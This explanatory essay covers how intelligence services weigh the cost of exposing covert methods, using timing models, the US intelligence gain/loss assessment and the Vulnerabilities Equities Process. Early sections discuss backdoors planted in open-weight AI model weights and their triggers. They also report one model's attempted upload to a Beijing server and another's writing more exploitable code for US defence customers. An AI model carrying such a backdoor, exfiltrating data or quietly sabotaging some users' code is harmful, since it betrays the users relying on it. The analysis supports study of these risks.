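# Exposure of a covert technique as a cost intelligence services weigh before using it

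## What it costs a service to have a method found out

Exposure cost is what an intelligence service stands to lose when outsiders learn of one of its secret methods. It might deter a state that could hide a backdoor in a public AI model from doing so. Discovery of the backdoor might reveal a technique the state would rather have saved for a more valuable target, or damage the reputation of every other product its companies sell. How much this matters depends on what a finder would learn and on how services generally assess their losses.

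How much a service loses through exposure depends on whether a method or a single implant is discovered. A method (or technique) is a reusable way of gaining secret access or influence, and an implant is one hidden instance of it in a particular product or system. A service that has worked out how to alter the start-up code of a certain make of router has a method; the altered code in the router at one embassy is an implant. If the embassy throws the router away, the service loses its access to that embassy. If the manufacturer learns how the alteration works, the service may lose its way into every router of that make, including those it has not yet altered. Services call it "burning" a method when they use it in a way that makes it unusable afterwards.

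Many methods rely on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor and therefore unpatched. A single discovery can end the flaw's value because the vendor can send the same patch to every customer, although customers who are slow to install it remain open to attack. Governments that find such flaws must choose between keeping them secret and telling the vendor. The United States makes this choice through a standing procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

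A service could instead hide a method in an AI model. A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief on Chinese AI (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), uses the term open-weight for models whose weights anyone is free to download, use and modify. People who download such a model can run it on their own machines without the developer's involvement. They can also examine their copy for as long as they like, and the developer cannot recall it.

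A weight implant is a backdoor in a model's weights. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, gives the usual description, in which the model produces the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and behaves normally on clean input. The paper traces the idea to work by Geigel in 2013. An attacker can train the backdoor into the model or edit it in later. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reported in November 2026 that Microsoft researchers had edited one in by modifying a handful of neurons.

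The trigger is the input or condition that activates the implant. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open model, planted a harmless one during training. A Latin phrase nine tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used it to study how such a signal travels through the network. The model behaves normally for users who never type the phrase. A trigger can also be something done to the model. Researchers have built backdoors that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further for their own purpose.

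### How a method comes out

A method is exposed when outsiders learn of it. This can happen when someone steals or leaks a service's toolbox, captures the method while it is in use, or discovers a dormant implant.

A toolbox leak is usually the worst of these for the owner. An insider or intruder copies the files, and a whole collection becomes public at once, sometimes with the manuals. The owner loses both the methods it was using and those it had held back to avoid exposing them. The standard examples are the Shadow Brokers' release of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Vault 7, WikiLeaks' publication of CIA material. A leak of policy documents does a different kind of harm. *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (Brookings, 2018) recounts Edward Snowden's 2013 leak, while he was an NSA contractor, of Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which set the rules for American cyber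 operations. Foreign governments could learn from it how Washington approved such operations, but vendors could not use it to patch anything.

Capture during use tends to do less damage than theft, because the defender gets only the methods used in one operation, not the service's whole collection. The defender does learn who the target was and what the intruder was after, which a stolen tool may not reveal. Whatever the operation had achieved by then can offset the loss. Brookings repeats the common view that Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked Iranian centrifuges, had already slowed Iran's progress toward a nuclear weapon when it was discovered in 2010.

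A service whose dormant implant is found has spent effort planting it and gained nothing from it yet. Its other losses depend on how much of the method the finder can reconstruct from one specimen, which varies a great deal. The finder may be able to prove that somebody tampered with a product without knowing who did it, how they got access to the product, or which customer they were targeting. In August 2026, for instance, Tom's Hardware reported that security researchers had found three backdoor-like implants in the firmware of Chinese-made routers sold worldwide. The headline, which the Hoover Institution carried in a digest of news about China, named no state as the culprit.

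The risk of exposure also depends on how many people could find the method. Few people will open up the router at one embassy, but an open-weight model may have millions of users, and any of them with the skill and curiosity can look for a backdoor for as long as copies survive. They may have few clues if the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

### The five parts of the cost

When a method is found out, the owner's losses beyond the current operation can be grouped under five headings: the method itself, other operations that share it, attribution, reuse by others, and trust in the owner's products and partners. This grouping is unofficial. The closest official equivalent in the public record is a passage of PPD-20, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, on the risks of an operation. Before approving one, officials had to assess intelligence gain or loss, retaliation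 and other effects on American networks and interests (including economic ones), the stability of the internet, and political gain or loss, including effects on relations with other countries and the creation of unwelcome norms of behaviour.

The most obvious loss is the method itself. Defenders patch the flaw or learn to recognise the trick, and the service must find a replacement. The White House acknowledged in the same directive that offensive capabilities can take "considerable time and effort" to develop if access and tools for a target do not already exist. The severity of the loss depends on what other methods the service has, and is fairly small if, for example, it has four other ways into the same telephone.

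Other operations may depend on the same method, and they can be worth more than the one that went wrong. Once defenders know what to look for, they search old logs and other networks, and a discovery in one country can end collection in several more. An operation's planners may have trouble estimating this loss in advance because they may not know who else relies on the method.

Attribution means that the victim or the wider world works out who was responsible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede in Joint Publication 3-12, the US military's doctrine for cyberspace operations, that tracing malicious activity to a person or state can be "exceptionally difficult". They also tell planners to consider possible retaliation for attacks that others attribute to American forces. A service that stays anonymous avoids much of the political damage of exposure, even if it loses the method.

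Someone who finds suspicious behaviour in an AI model may also be unable to tell whether it was designed or accidental. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reported on a test of the Chinese open-weight model by the Canadian AI company Cohere. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), a second-hand summary of the company's account and of TechCrunch's reporting, gives the details. While writing a rule for catching malware downloads, the model tried to send a short placeholder text to a storage account in Beijing. The test environment blocked the request. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and a clean re-run of the same prompt went normally. The company could not say whether anyone had intended it, and researchers whom TechCrunch consulted thought a quirk of training was more likely. A state caught with an implant in a model's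 weights could cite the same doubt, at least where the behaviour was this vague. A precise trigger with a precise and damaging effect would be harder to explain away.

Reuse by others is the harm from exposure that reaches bystanders as well as the owner. Rival services and criminals can use an exposed tool against anyone who has not patched. The owner's own citizens and companies often run the same software as its targets, so the tool may be used against them too. A leaked tool may be ready to run, whereas a captured sample can take real skill to rebuild. Anyone who learned the trigger for a backdoor in an open-weight model could use it against everybody still running that model.

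The last loss is trust, which is also the hardest to measure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recalled the case of the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that their equipment posed a direct threat to American networks, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. That figure covers only spending on the customers' side and not the sellers' loss of a market. In the report's account, the process began with a warning, which suggests that suspicion can be expensive well before anyone produces an implant in public.

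China now has much of this kind of trust to lose in AI. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from one per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025, and that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had over 700 million downloads. A proven implant in one Chinese model would cast doubt on the others, including those whose developers had nothing to do with it. Ambiguous findings already attract attention. Besides the Cohere episode, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. Its code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. This result does not by itself show that anyone planned the difference.

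The House Homeland Security Committee also observed that companies adapt and rename open-weight models and build them into other products, that tracing these derivatives is far harder than locating a piece of equipment, and that replacing them can take months. Some customers would therefore keep using a suspect model despite the loss of trust, because they did not know they had it or were unwilling to do the work of removing it.

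Exposing a method also harms the service's partners. A company that quietly helped the service, or an allied agency that lent it the method, will be warier the next time.

### The intelligence gain/loss assessment

American forces routinely make a limited version of this calculation, called an intelligence gain/loss (IGL) assessment. It appears in Joint Publication 3-12, which the Joint Chiefs first issued in February 2013 and updated in June 2018, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes government records.

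When a commander acts inside networks that an adversary controls, or that belong to neither side, the action could compromise sources and methods already in use to collect intelligence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore require an intelligence gain/loss (IGL) assessment beforehand, "to the maximum extent practicable", and commanders use it to weigh the risks of the cyber operation against achieving the same objective in some other way. Earlier, while cyber forces are still trying to get into a target, they must coordinate all such efforts with the intelligence agencies, partly to identify gain/loss problems.

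Suppose an agency has been reading the mail on an enemy headquarters' server for two years, and a commander wants to switch the server off on the morning of an attack. This would cause some hours of confusion, but the agency would lose the mail from that morning on. It might also lose the method, because the engineers who restore the server will want to know how the intruder got in and may then check the other headquarters. If an air strike on the local power station would cause the same confusion, the agency could keep its method, though it would get no mail until the power returned. Exposing even a mediocre method may then be a mistake. If the commander has no other option, exposing a good method may be justified. The decision therefore depends on the alternatives as much as on the importance of the target.

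The assessment is harder in practice because other American agencies and foreign partners may be working in the same networks, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff cite the number of them as a complication. The people making the assessment may also be biased. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary called it a valid concern that giving intelligence agencies a smaller role in these decisions would put military operations ahead of intelligence needs. It linked this concern to the 2009 decision to place US Cyber Command and the NSA under a single leader.

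An IGL assessment deals mainly with the first two parts of exposure cost, the method and the other operations that share it. PPD-20 covered more, but its risk criteria applied to operations meant to disrupt, damage or manipulate something. The White House left ordinary computer espionage to existing procedures, which the directive does not describe, except that any kind of operation needed the president's specific approval if it was reasonably likely to have significant consequences, including serious harm to foreign policy. President Trump rescinded the directive in August 2018, but it remains a useful record of what officials once thought they should weigh. According to WorkScoop, critics had complained that its interagency process needlessly delayed operations, while defenders valued it as a way to account for all the possible repercussions of an attack.

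### What outsiders can see of the calculation

States keep their calculations mostly secret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep their detailed planning considerations for cyber operations in a classified appendix. PPD-20 was top secret, and the public can read it because Snowden leaked it. Even the congressional report on Chinese models draws on classified briefings and has a classified annex.

The evidence comes from published procedures, leaks, court records and observed behaviour, and each has its own bias. Procedures show which factors officials are supposed to consider, but seldom how much weight they give to each. Leaks depend on what a leaker could reach and chose to release. Court records cover only the cases that prosecutors or plaintiffs brought. Observed behaviour is limited to operations that somebody caught, so it includes few traces of those a service considered and rejected. Much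 of the material is also American, and applying it to Chinese or Russian services requires some inference.

There are almost no observed cases of states covertly tampering with AI models. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. States could have considered the consequences of exposure and held back, but they could also have seen no use for an implant in a model's weights, or have planted one that nobody has found yet.

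## When to use a secret method and when to save it

An intelligence gain/loss assessment compares an operation with the alternatives available that day. A service also has to consider whether there will be a better occasion to use the same method later. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that this problem has the same structure for many kinds of secret, such as double agents, cracked codes, spies, new weapons and sudden changes in a routine that an opponent has come to expect. Each can surprise an opponent, but usually only at the risk of revealing how the owner did it.

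A double agent whom the enemy trusts can pass on one large lie, after which the enemy will probably stop believing him. If his handlers use the lie for a minor raid, they will not have it for an invasion, but if they hold it back for years, the enemy may find him out first.

### Protecting a cracked code

Britain faced this problem in the Second World War with Ultra, its name for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park read much of what Germany sent on its Enigma cipher machines, and the Germans could have made their system safe if they had learned of this. The British government probably did not knowingly let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry to protect Ultra, although this is the best-known story of restraint. Anthony Cave Brown told it in *Bodyguard of Lies*, but Axelrod noted that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed it. Harry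 Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, saw no substance in claims that Ultra was of value during the Blitz, as he said in a lecture at King's College London, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992).

There is better evidence of restraint in the Mediterranean, where decrypts guided British attacks on the ships supplying the Axis armies in North Africa. Hinsley (1993), in a talk at Cambridge, described the standing procedure. Before attacking a ship, commanders had to send an aircraft or submarine, without telling its crew why, to a position where it would sight the ship. The crew then sent a sighting signal, which the enemy intercepted. The Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aeroplanes.

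The procedure did not prevent the British from doing great damage. In his lecture Hinsley put the losses at 33 per cent of the cargo sent in the second half of August 1942 and 45 per cent in October, the month in which the battle of El Alamein began. (The Cambridge talk gave a higher figure, 60 per cent of the shipping, for the period just before the battle.)

Hiding the use of Ultra was harder in the Atlantic, where the British used it mainly to steer convoys away from German submarines. The Germans could see that they were finding fewer convoys even though they had more submarines at sea. British pilots therefore had instructions to tell German interrogators about a miraculous radar that could detect a submerged submarine from hundreds of miles away. According to Hinsley, a German enquiry considered whether Enigma was unsafe but blamed the radar.

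The British also learned how much losing the source would hurt them. In February 1942 the submarines switched to a new version of Enigma that used four wheels at a time instead of three, and Bletchley could not read their messages until December. When the submarines returned to the North Atlantic that autumn, Allied losses on the convoy routes rose enormously.

This kind of restraint differs from saving a method for a major occasion. The British used Ultra constantly, but accepted delays and extra work to improve their chances of keeping it secret. A service that can invent a convincing cover story may not have to choose between using a method and saving it.

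### A threshold for the stakes

Where no cover story is available, the owner of a secret method has to decide how important an occasion must be to justify using it. Axelrod illustrated this decision with a die. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and players collect $3 for every spot showing when they stop. A player who always accepts the first roll makes $7 on average. Holding out for a three or better raises the average to $8.25, but holding out for a six loses $3 on average because the player pays for too many rolls.

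Axelrod proved that the best strategy in his model of such a game is to act only when the stakes reach a certain threshold. The model assumes that the player maximises average winnings and cannot influence which occasions arise. He also showed that a threshold is not always best in a broader class of models, where conditions in one period can affect those in the next.

In 2014 Axelrod adapted the idea to computer intrusion with Rumen Iliev, a colleague at Michigan. *Timing of cyber conflict* considers a state that has a way into a target's computers and can use it now or wait. The state knows the present stakes, *s*, which are how much it would gain by using the method now. It does not know next year's stakes, but it knows how often each level tends to occur. It picks a threshold, *T*, and uses the method whenever *s* is at least *T*. The average gain on those occasions is *G(T)*. If the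 stakes follow the roll of a die and the threshold is four, the state acts on a four, five or six, and *G(4)* is 5.

Two probabilities describe how durable the method is. Stealth, *S*, is the probability that the method will still be usable next period if the state uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is that probability if the state does not use it now. Both depend on the target as well as the method, since a careful target notices more intrusions and installs patches sooner. Stealth has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech, because an attack that everybody notices still has high stealth if the victim cannot stop the next one.

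The last factor is the discount rate, *w*, which reflects that a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9, so a dollar a year from now is worth 90 cents today.

Let *V* be the value of owning the method while it still works. If the stakes reach the threshold, the state gains *G(T)* on average and has a chance *S* of still owning the method next year, which is worth *wSV* today. If they do not, it gains nothing now and keeps the method with probability *P*, which is worth *wPV*. Weighting the two outcomes by how likely they are gives:

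V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

*V* appears on both sides because a method that survives the year presents its owner with the same choice again. Moving every term that contains *V* to the left and dividing gives the value directly:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]

Suppose that persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and the threshold is four. Half of all rolls reach the threshold and the average gain is 5, so the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The first part of the bottom is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, and the second is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18. The value is therefore 2.5 / 0.46, or 5.43. The same calculation for every threshold gives these results:

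| Use the method on a roll of | Chance of use each year | Average gain per use | Value of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 or more | 5/6 | 4 | 5.75 |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 or more | 1/2 | 5 | 5.43 |
| 5 or more | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6 | 2.94 |

A threshold of three is best, but two is almost as good. In this example, being too patient is much worse than being too eager. An owner who acts on every roll loses only about five per cent of the method's potential value, while one who waits for a six loses half.

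Comparing the two choices on a single occasion explains the best threshold. Using the method now is worth *s* + *wSV*, and saving it is worth *wPV*, so the owner should use it when *s* is greater than *w(P − S)V*. This quantity is the whole exposure cost in the model: the extra chance of losing the method by using it, multiplied by the discounted value of still having it. With the best threshold, it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so the owner should use the method on a roll of three but not on a roll of two, which is slightly too low.

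### What makes waiting worthwhile

Axelrod and Iliev calculated how the best threshold changes with persistence, setting stealth at half of persistence. When persistence is 0.4 or less, the owner should act on any roll, because the method will probably be gone by next year. The best threshold rises to two when persistence is between 0.5 and 0.7, to three at 0.8 and 0.9, and to four when an unused method is certain to survive. The threshold rises even though stealth also increases across these examples, and higher stealth by itself would favour earlier use.

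When persistence is held at 0.8 and only stealth varies, the best threshold is three for stealth of 0.4 or lower, two at 0.5 and 0.6, and one at 0.7 and above. When stealth reaches 0.8, it equals persistence, so using the method does not increase the risk of losing it and there is no reason to hold back. Stealth and persistence both make a method more valuable, but they have opposite effects on how long to save it.

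The range of possible stakes also matters. Criminals who sell stolen credit card numbers have much the same opportunity each month, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that they should use a method as soon and for as long as they can. Stakes vary more in relations between states, because a war or a grave crisis can matter far more than anything in an ordinary year. Axelrod and Iliev represent this with a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, as before, their formula favours waiting for one of the top three faces, worth 8 or more. With the ordinary die, it favoured acting on any of the top four.

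Setting the wrong threshold also loses more value on the skewed die. An owner who acts on every roll gives up about 19 per cent of the method's best value, compared with five per cent on the ordinary die. The loss from acting too soon therefore depends heavily on how often high-stakes occasions arise and how high the stakes are, and a state has few past cases from which to estimate either.

A government that sees only minor intrusions in quiet years may be wrong to conclude that its opponents have nothing better, since they could be saving their best methods for a crisis.

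### Stuxnet and everyday espionage

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to several past cases. The first was Stuxnet, which reached the control system of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. They judged its persistence low because it relied on four zero-days. They considered its stealth comparatively good because it damaged the machines in short bursts of excessive speed, hid the changes from the control panel and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were very high for the United States and Israel, because delaying Iran before it could build a weapon was worth much more than delaying it afterwards. All of this favoured immediate use, and the attackers seem to have used it as soon as they could.

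The estimate of persistence is open to question. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently rediscovered only three to five per cent of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox over three years. They infer that a method based on such flaws would have had a persistence close to 1. If Stuxnet's four flaws had been equally obscure, the probability of all four surviving another year would have been about 0.93 or more. The true figure could have been lower, because Iran might have changed its equipment or a routine software update might have accidentally closed one of the flaws. But the paper does not establish that persistence was low, and if it was high, the model would have given a weaker reason to use Stuxnet soon.

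Vigilant targets often caught routine Chinese espionage against American companies and defence contractors, and the stakes on a typical day were modest, so one might have expected China to save its methods. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have used them anyway because it thought they would soon stop working, or because it expected that they would probably stay hidden from careless targets, some of which took years to notice an intrusion.

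Either explanation is possible, but nobody measured persistence or stealth independently of the behaviour they were supposed to explain. The model also allows a third explanation. If stealing industrial secrets brings about the same benefit every month, the stakes are nearly constant, and it made sense for China to use its methods continuously, however long they were likely to last. An observer who can choose among persistence, stealth and stakes after the event can make almost any early attack look rational.

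Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Having a method this easy to detect would normally be a reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev infer that Iran must have thought the stakes were high because it wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive after Stuxnet.

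In one of their cases, Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China made a mistake. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports of rare earths, a group of minerals needed in electronics and cars. In September 2010 it stopped exporting them during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that the threat would not work again. Axelrod and Iliev treat the power to cut off supplies as a method with very high persistence and very low stealth, and think China should have saved it for a more serious crisis. That advice seems sensible, but it means that they count a state's behaviour as support for their model when it matches the model's recommendation, and as an error when it doesn't.

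These cases therefore illustrate the model but do not test it. A test would need estimates of persistence, stealth and stakes made before each decision. It would also need to include cases in which a state considered an attack but decided to wait, and outsiders rarely learn of those. Axelrod and Iliev make one prediction that is easier to check. They predict that as more people look for software flaws, each flaw is more likely to be found, so persistence falls, owners use their methods sooner and the price of each method drops, though prices could still rise if the number of buyers grew.

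The model is mainly useful for advising a decision-maker. In *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack*, a short video for his university, Axelrod (2014) described the paper as an attempt at a small first step and hoped that others would develop further models.

### Can anyone measure the inputs?

Elisabeth Paulson and Christopher Griffin of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory took up the invitation in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*. They accept that the historical record is good enough to estimate stealth and persistence, though with difficulty. Their main complaint is that the stakes are too poorly defined to be useful, because officials in a polarised political setting regard every situation as high-stakes. They also object that the model draws each year's stakes independently, when crises usually grow out of earlier ones.

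Both objections are reasonable. Their description of the threshold as "immeasurable" is less fair, because the owner calculates it from the other quantities. But the calculation does require a scale for comparing, say, a stolen aircraft design with advance warning of a war, and Axelrod and Iliev do not provide one. They acknowledge that better understanding is most needed in estimating the gains and losses from using a method.

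Paulson and Griffin also think that the model neglects the damage that can follow exposure. Their example is the diplomatic harm after Germany discovered that the United States had allegedly tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Their alternative drops the stakes and the threshold. It assigns a gain *G(t)* and a loss *L(t)* to each period, and looks for the time *τ* at which using the method is worth most:

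V(τ) = P^τ w^τ G(τ) + Σ over t > τ of w^t { E[G(t)] S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] (1 − S^(t−τ)) }

The first term is the gain at the moment of use, reduced for delay and for the chance that the method has stopped working in the meantime. The sum covers every later period. In each one, the operation is still hidden with probability *S^(t−τ)* and yields an expected gain of *E[G(t)]*. Otherwise the victim has discovered it and the owner suffers the expected loss, which is a negative number. Exposure can therefore harm the owner year after year, as a damaged alliance might.

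In the model, when gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily over time, the owner should use the method at once if its total value is positive and never use it otherwise. Waiting cannot help because no better occasion will arrive. This is a useful check on an operation whose benefits will not grow, but it excludes the chance of a better occasion later, which is the reason to save a method.

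Paulson and Griffin therefore tried a second version in which the gain moves up or down by a fixed step each period. They simulated this 10,000 times over ten periods, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.2. The best time to attack was typically the last period when the step was small, but usually around the first when the step was ten times larger. They concluded that uncertainty about future gains can encourage early use.

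This conclusion is shaky. The best moment in each simulation was picked after the gains were known, which a real planner could not do. The paper's own Stuxnet example also points in the opposite direction. With persistence at 0.2 and stealth at 0.8, immediate use was always best when the gains varied little, but only about 35 per cent of the time when they varied more. For Chinese espionage, the two versions give conflicting results, with immediate attack favoured when gains are constant but almost never when they vary only slightly.

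The formula is also flawed because it applies *P^τ*, the chance that the method survives until its first use, only to the gain at that moment. It counts later gains and losses in full, even though the method may have stopped working before anyone used it.

The alternative has the same measurement problem. Paulson and Griffin suggest that officials could rank gains and losses or agree on estimates. In their examples, they simply chose the numbers, such as a gain of 5 and a loss of 2 for Stuxnet. An official who cannot say how high the stakes are will have as much trouble drawing a curve of gains and losses over several years. Their lasting contribution is to make losses a separate part of the calculation.

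### Losses beyond the method itself

Axelrod and Iliev's worked examples include only the first of the five parts of exposure cost, the loss of the method itself. They leave out disruption to other operations that share the method, complaints from allies and retaliation by victims.

Axelrod and Iliev noted that Stuxnet's escape onto other computers had effects that its designers probably did not weigh properly. It broke a precedent against using cyber attacks for industrial sabotage. It also alerted operators of power stations and similar plants, in the United States and elsewhere, to a danger they had thought hypothetical, and Axelrod and Iliev count this as a benefit. They say that such effects belong in *G(T)*, the gain from using the method. This is possible in principle, but their numbers do not include these effects, and including them can change the answer considerably.

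Suppose that every use which destroys the method in the table also reveals who was responsible, and that the owner then suffers a political loss of 5. With stealth at 0.4, this happens 60 per cent of the time, so the expected loss from each use is 3. The best threshold rises from three to four, and the value of the method falls from 5.77 to 2.17. Using the method on a roll of one or two now does more harm than good, even if the owner cares nothing about the future.

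Harm to related operations, by contrast, depends on the value of the owner's other operations that use the same method. If operations worth 10 to the owner would end too, they add 0.9 × 0.4 × 10, or 3.6, to the expected loss from each use. An operation that looks worthwhile to the team running it may then be a mistake for the service as a whole.

In both models, a service whose unused method is discovered loses only the method. That is reasonable for a software flaw the service has only written down, since whoever finds the flaw learns nothing about the service. It is less reasonable for a dormant implant in somebody's product, because the finder may be able to trace it to the service.

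## How governments decide whether to keep or disclose a flaw

The timing models leave out the owner's own citizens, who often run the same software as the target. Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a popular firewall that gives access to several foreign ministries and also to American hospitals. If the agency keeps quiet, it can read the ministries' mail, but a hostile service or a criminal gang may find the same flaw and attack the hospitals. If it tells the manufacturer, everyone gets the patch, including the ministries.

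The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to keep or disclose a flaw. "Equities" are the competing interests of its departments. The process dates from February 2010, but the policy behind it was secret for years, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had to sue for a redacted copy. In November 2017 the White House released the unclassified parts of a new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. Under the charter, agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

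### One flaw's path through the process

A flaw enters the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means the government found it after 16 February 2010, when the original policy took effect. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it or information about it is in the public domain. The firewall flaw qualifies, so the NSA must report it to the VEP's executive secretariat as soon as practicable. The report describes the flaw, identifies the affected products and recommends either disseminating or restricting the information. In this example, the NSA recommends restricting it.

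The secretariat has one business day after acknowledging the submission to notify the other agencies and ask whether they have an equity at stake. An agency that claims one has five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation. The Department of Homeland Security might object because it worries about the hospitals, while the CIA might agree because it wants the ministries' mail. The NSA's experts then have seven business days to discuss the matter with the objectors and the secretariat. If they still disagree, they draw up options for the Equities Review Board.

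Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. The Department of Defense (which includes the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Justice Department have obvious uses for a secret flaw. The others are Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the White House budget office. The board meets monthly, or sooner if something is urgent, and tries to reach a consensus. If the members can't agree, they vote on a preliminary decision.

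An agency with a stake in the decision has five business days to contest it, and an objection sends the dispute to the National Security Council (NSC). If the board voted for disclosure, the government tells the vendor nothing until the NSC process has settled the dispute. The charter sets no deadline for settling it, so the hospitals may remain exposed for some time even if the objection fails.

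If the decision is to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it informs the vendor, within seven business days if possible, and should then check whether the vendor has dealt with the problem. If the decision is to restrict the flaw, the board reconsiders every year until the government discloses it, it becomes public or someone mitigates it in another way. If an agency catches somebody else exploiting a flaw the government is keeping, the agency must tell the secretariat immediately, and discussions must begin by the next business day.

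The government also has options between silence and full disclosure. It can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, limit its own use of the flaw, inform allied governments at a classified level, or tell the vendor indirectly. In the firewall case, it might advise hospitals to switch off a risky feature without explaining why. The hospitals would be safer, but a careful foreign ministry might follow the same advice.

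### What the agencies weigh

Officials have a list of considerations, divided into four groups. The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, a fact sheet released with the charter, contains the same list.

| Group | What officials consider | Entries on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | How widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely attackers are to learn of the flaw, and whether a patch would reach most users | 16 |
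| Intelligence, law enforcement and operational | What the flaw has yielded and might yield, whether it helps against important targets, whether other means exist, and whether disclosure would reveal sources or methods | 7 |
| Commercial | The risk to relations with industry if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out | 1 |
| International partnership | The risk to foreign relations if the government's knowledge came out | 1 |

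The number of entries in each group is a poor guide to its weight, because the public documents contain no scoring formula and one answer can decide a case. But the list devotes much more space to reuse by others than an intelligence gain/loss assessment would. Attribution and trust, which may matter most for an implant in a commercial product, are covered only by the one commercial entry and the one international entry.

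Some defensive considerations favor keeping a flaw secret. Attackers can compare a product before and after a patch, work out what the vendor changed, and attack customers who have not updated. Officials therefore have to estimate how many users will install the patch and how soon. If hospitals rarely update their firewalls, disclosure could make them less safe for a while.

One operational consideration, as in an intelligence gain/loss assessment, is whether the government can get the same benefit another way. An agency that admits it has an alternative weakens its own case for keeping the flaw secret, and the other board members may know too little about its methods to challenge its answer.

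The decision to keep or disclose a flaw also depends on which flaws have already been disclosed. An agency with four ways into the ministries could disclose three of them, one at a time, because each time it would still have another. The fourth would then look indispensable, even if it was the flaw that most endangered the hospitals. The board could avoid this only by comparing all four together, but agencies submit flaws individually as they find them.

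Officials must also ask whether telling the vendor about a flaw would reveal intelligence sources or methods. If the NSA had learned of the firewall flaw by watching a Russian team use it, reporting it promptly to the manufacturer might alert the Russians that someone was watching them. If the NSA had used the flaw for two years, the ministries' engineers could search their old logs after the patch and work out what they had lost. If it had found the flaw with an unusual search technique, a detailed report might help the vendor reproduce the technique and find similar flaws that the agency was still using.

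A flaw that no one has used is safer to disclose than one with a long operational history, because there are no old intrusions for victims to discover. A service therefore has some reason to disclose a flaw early if it doubts it will ever need it.

The danger to the owner's own public also affects when the owner should attack. In the earlier example with an ordinary die, persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4, the owner did best by waiting for a roll of three or more. Suppose that keeping the flaw open also carries a ten per cent chance each year of an attack at home that does damage of 20, an expected damage of 2 a year. The owner should then use the flaw on any roll, and its value falls from 5.77 to 2.34. If the expected damage were more than 3.5 a year, no threshold would make the flaw worth keeping.

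The result is different if the stakes vary more. With the die whose faces are worth 1 to 32, the owner should still wait for a face worth 8 or more, even with an annual loss of 2. Despite the danger to its own citizens, a government can therefore have a reason to save a flaw for a war, but only if it expects the flaw to be very valuable in one.

### How often the government discloses

The public knows little about the results of the VEP, and most of that comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which is a few lines long. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that it had reconsidered. The appendix does not include the number of flaws the government kept.

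The ten reconsidered flaws are evidence that the annual review is more than a formality. They also imply that the government was withholding at least ten flaws when the year began.

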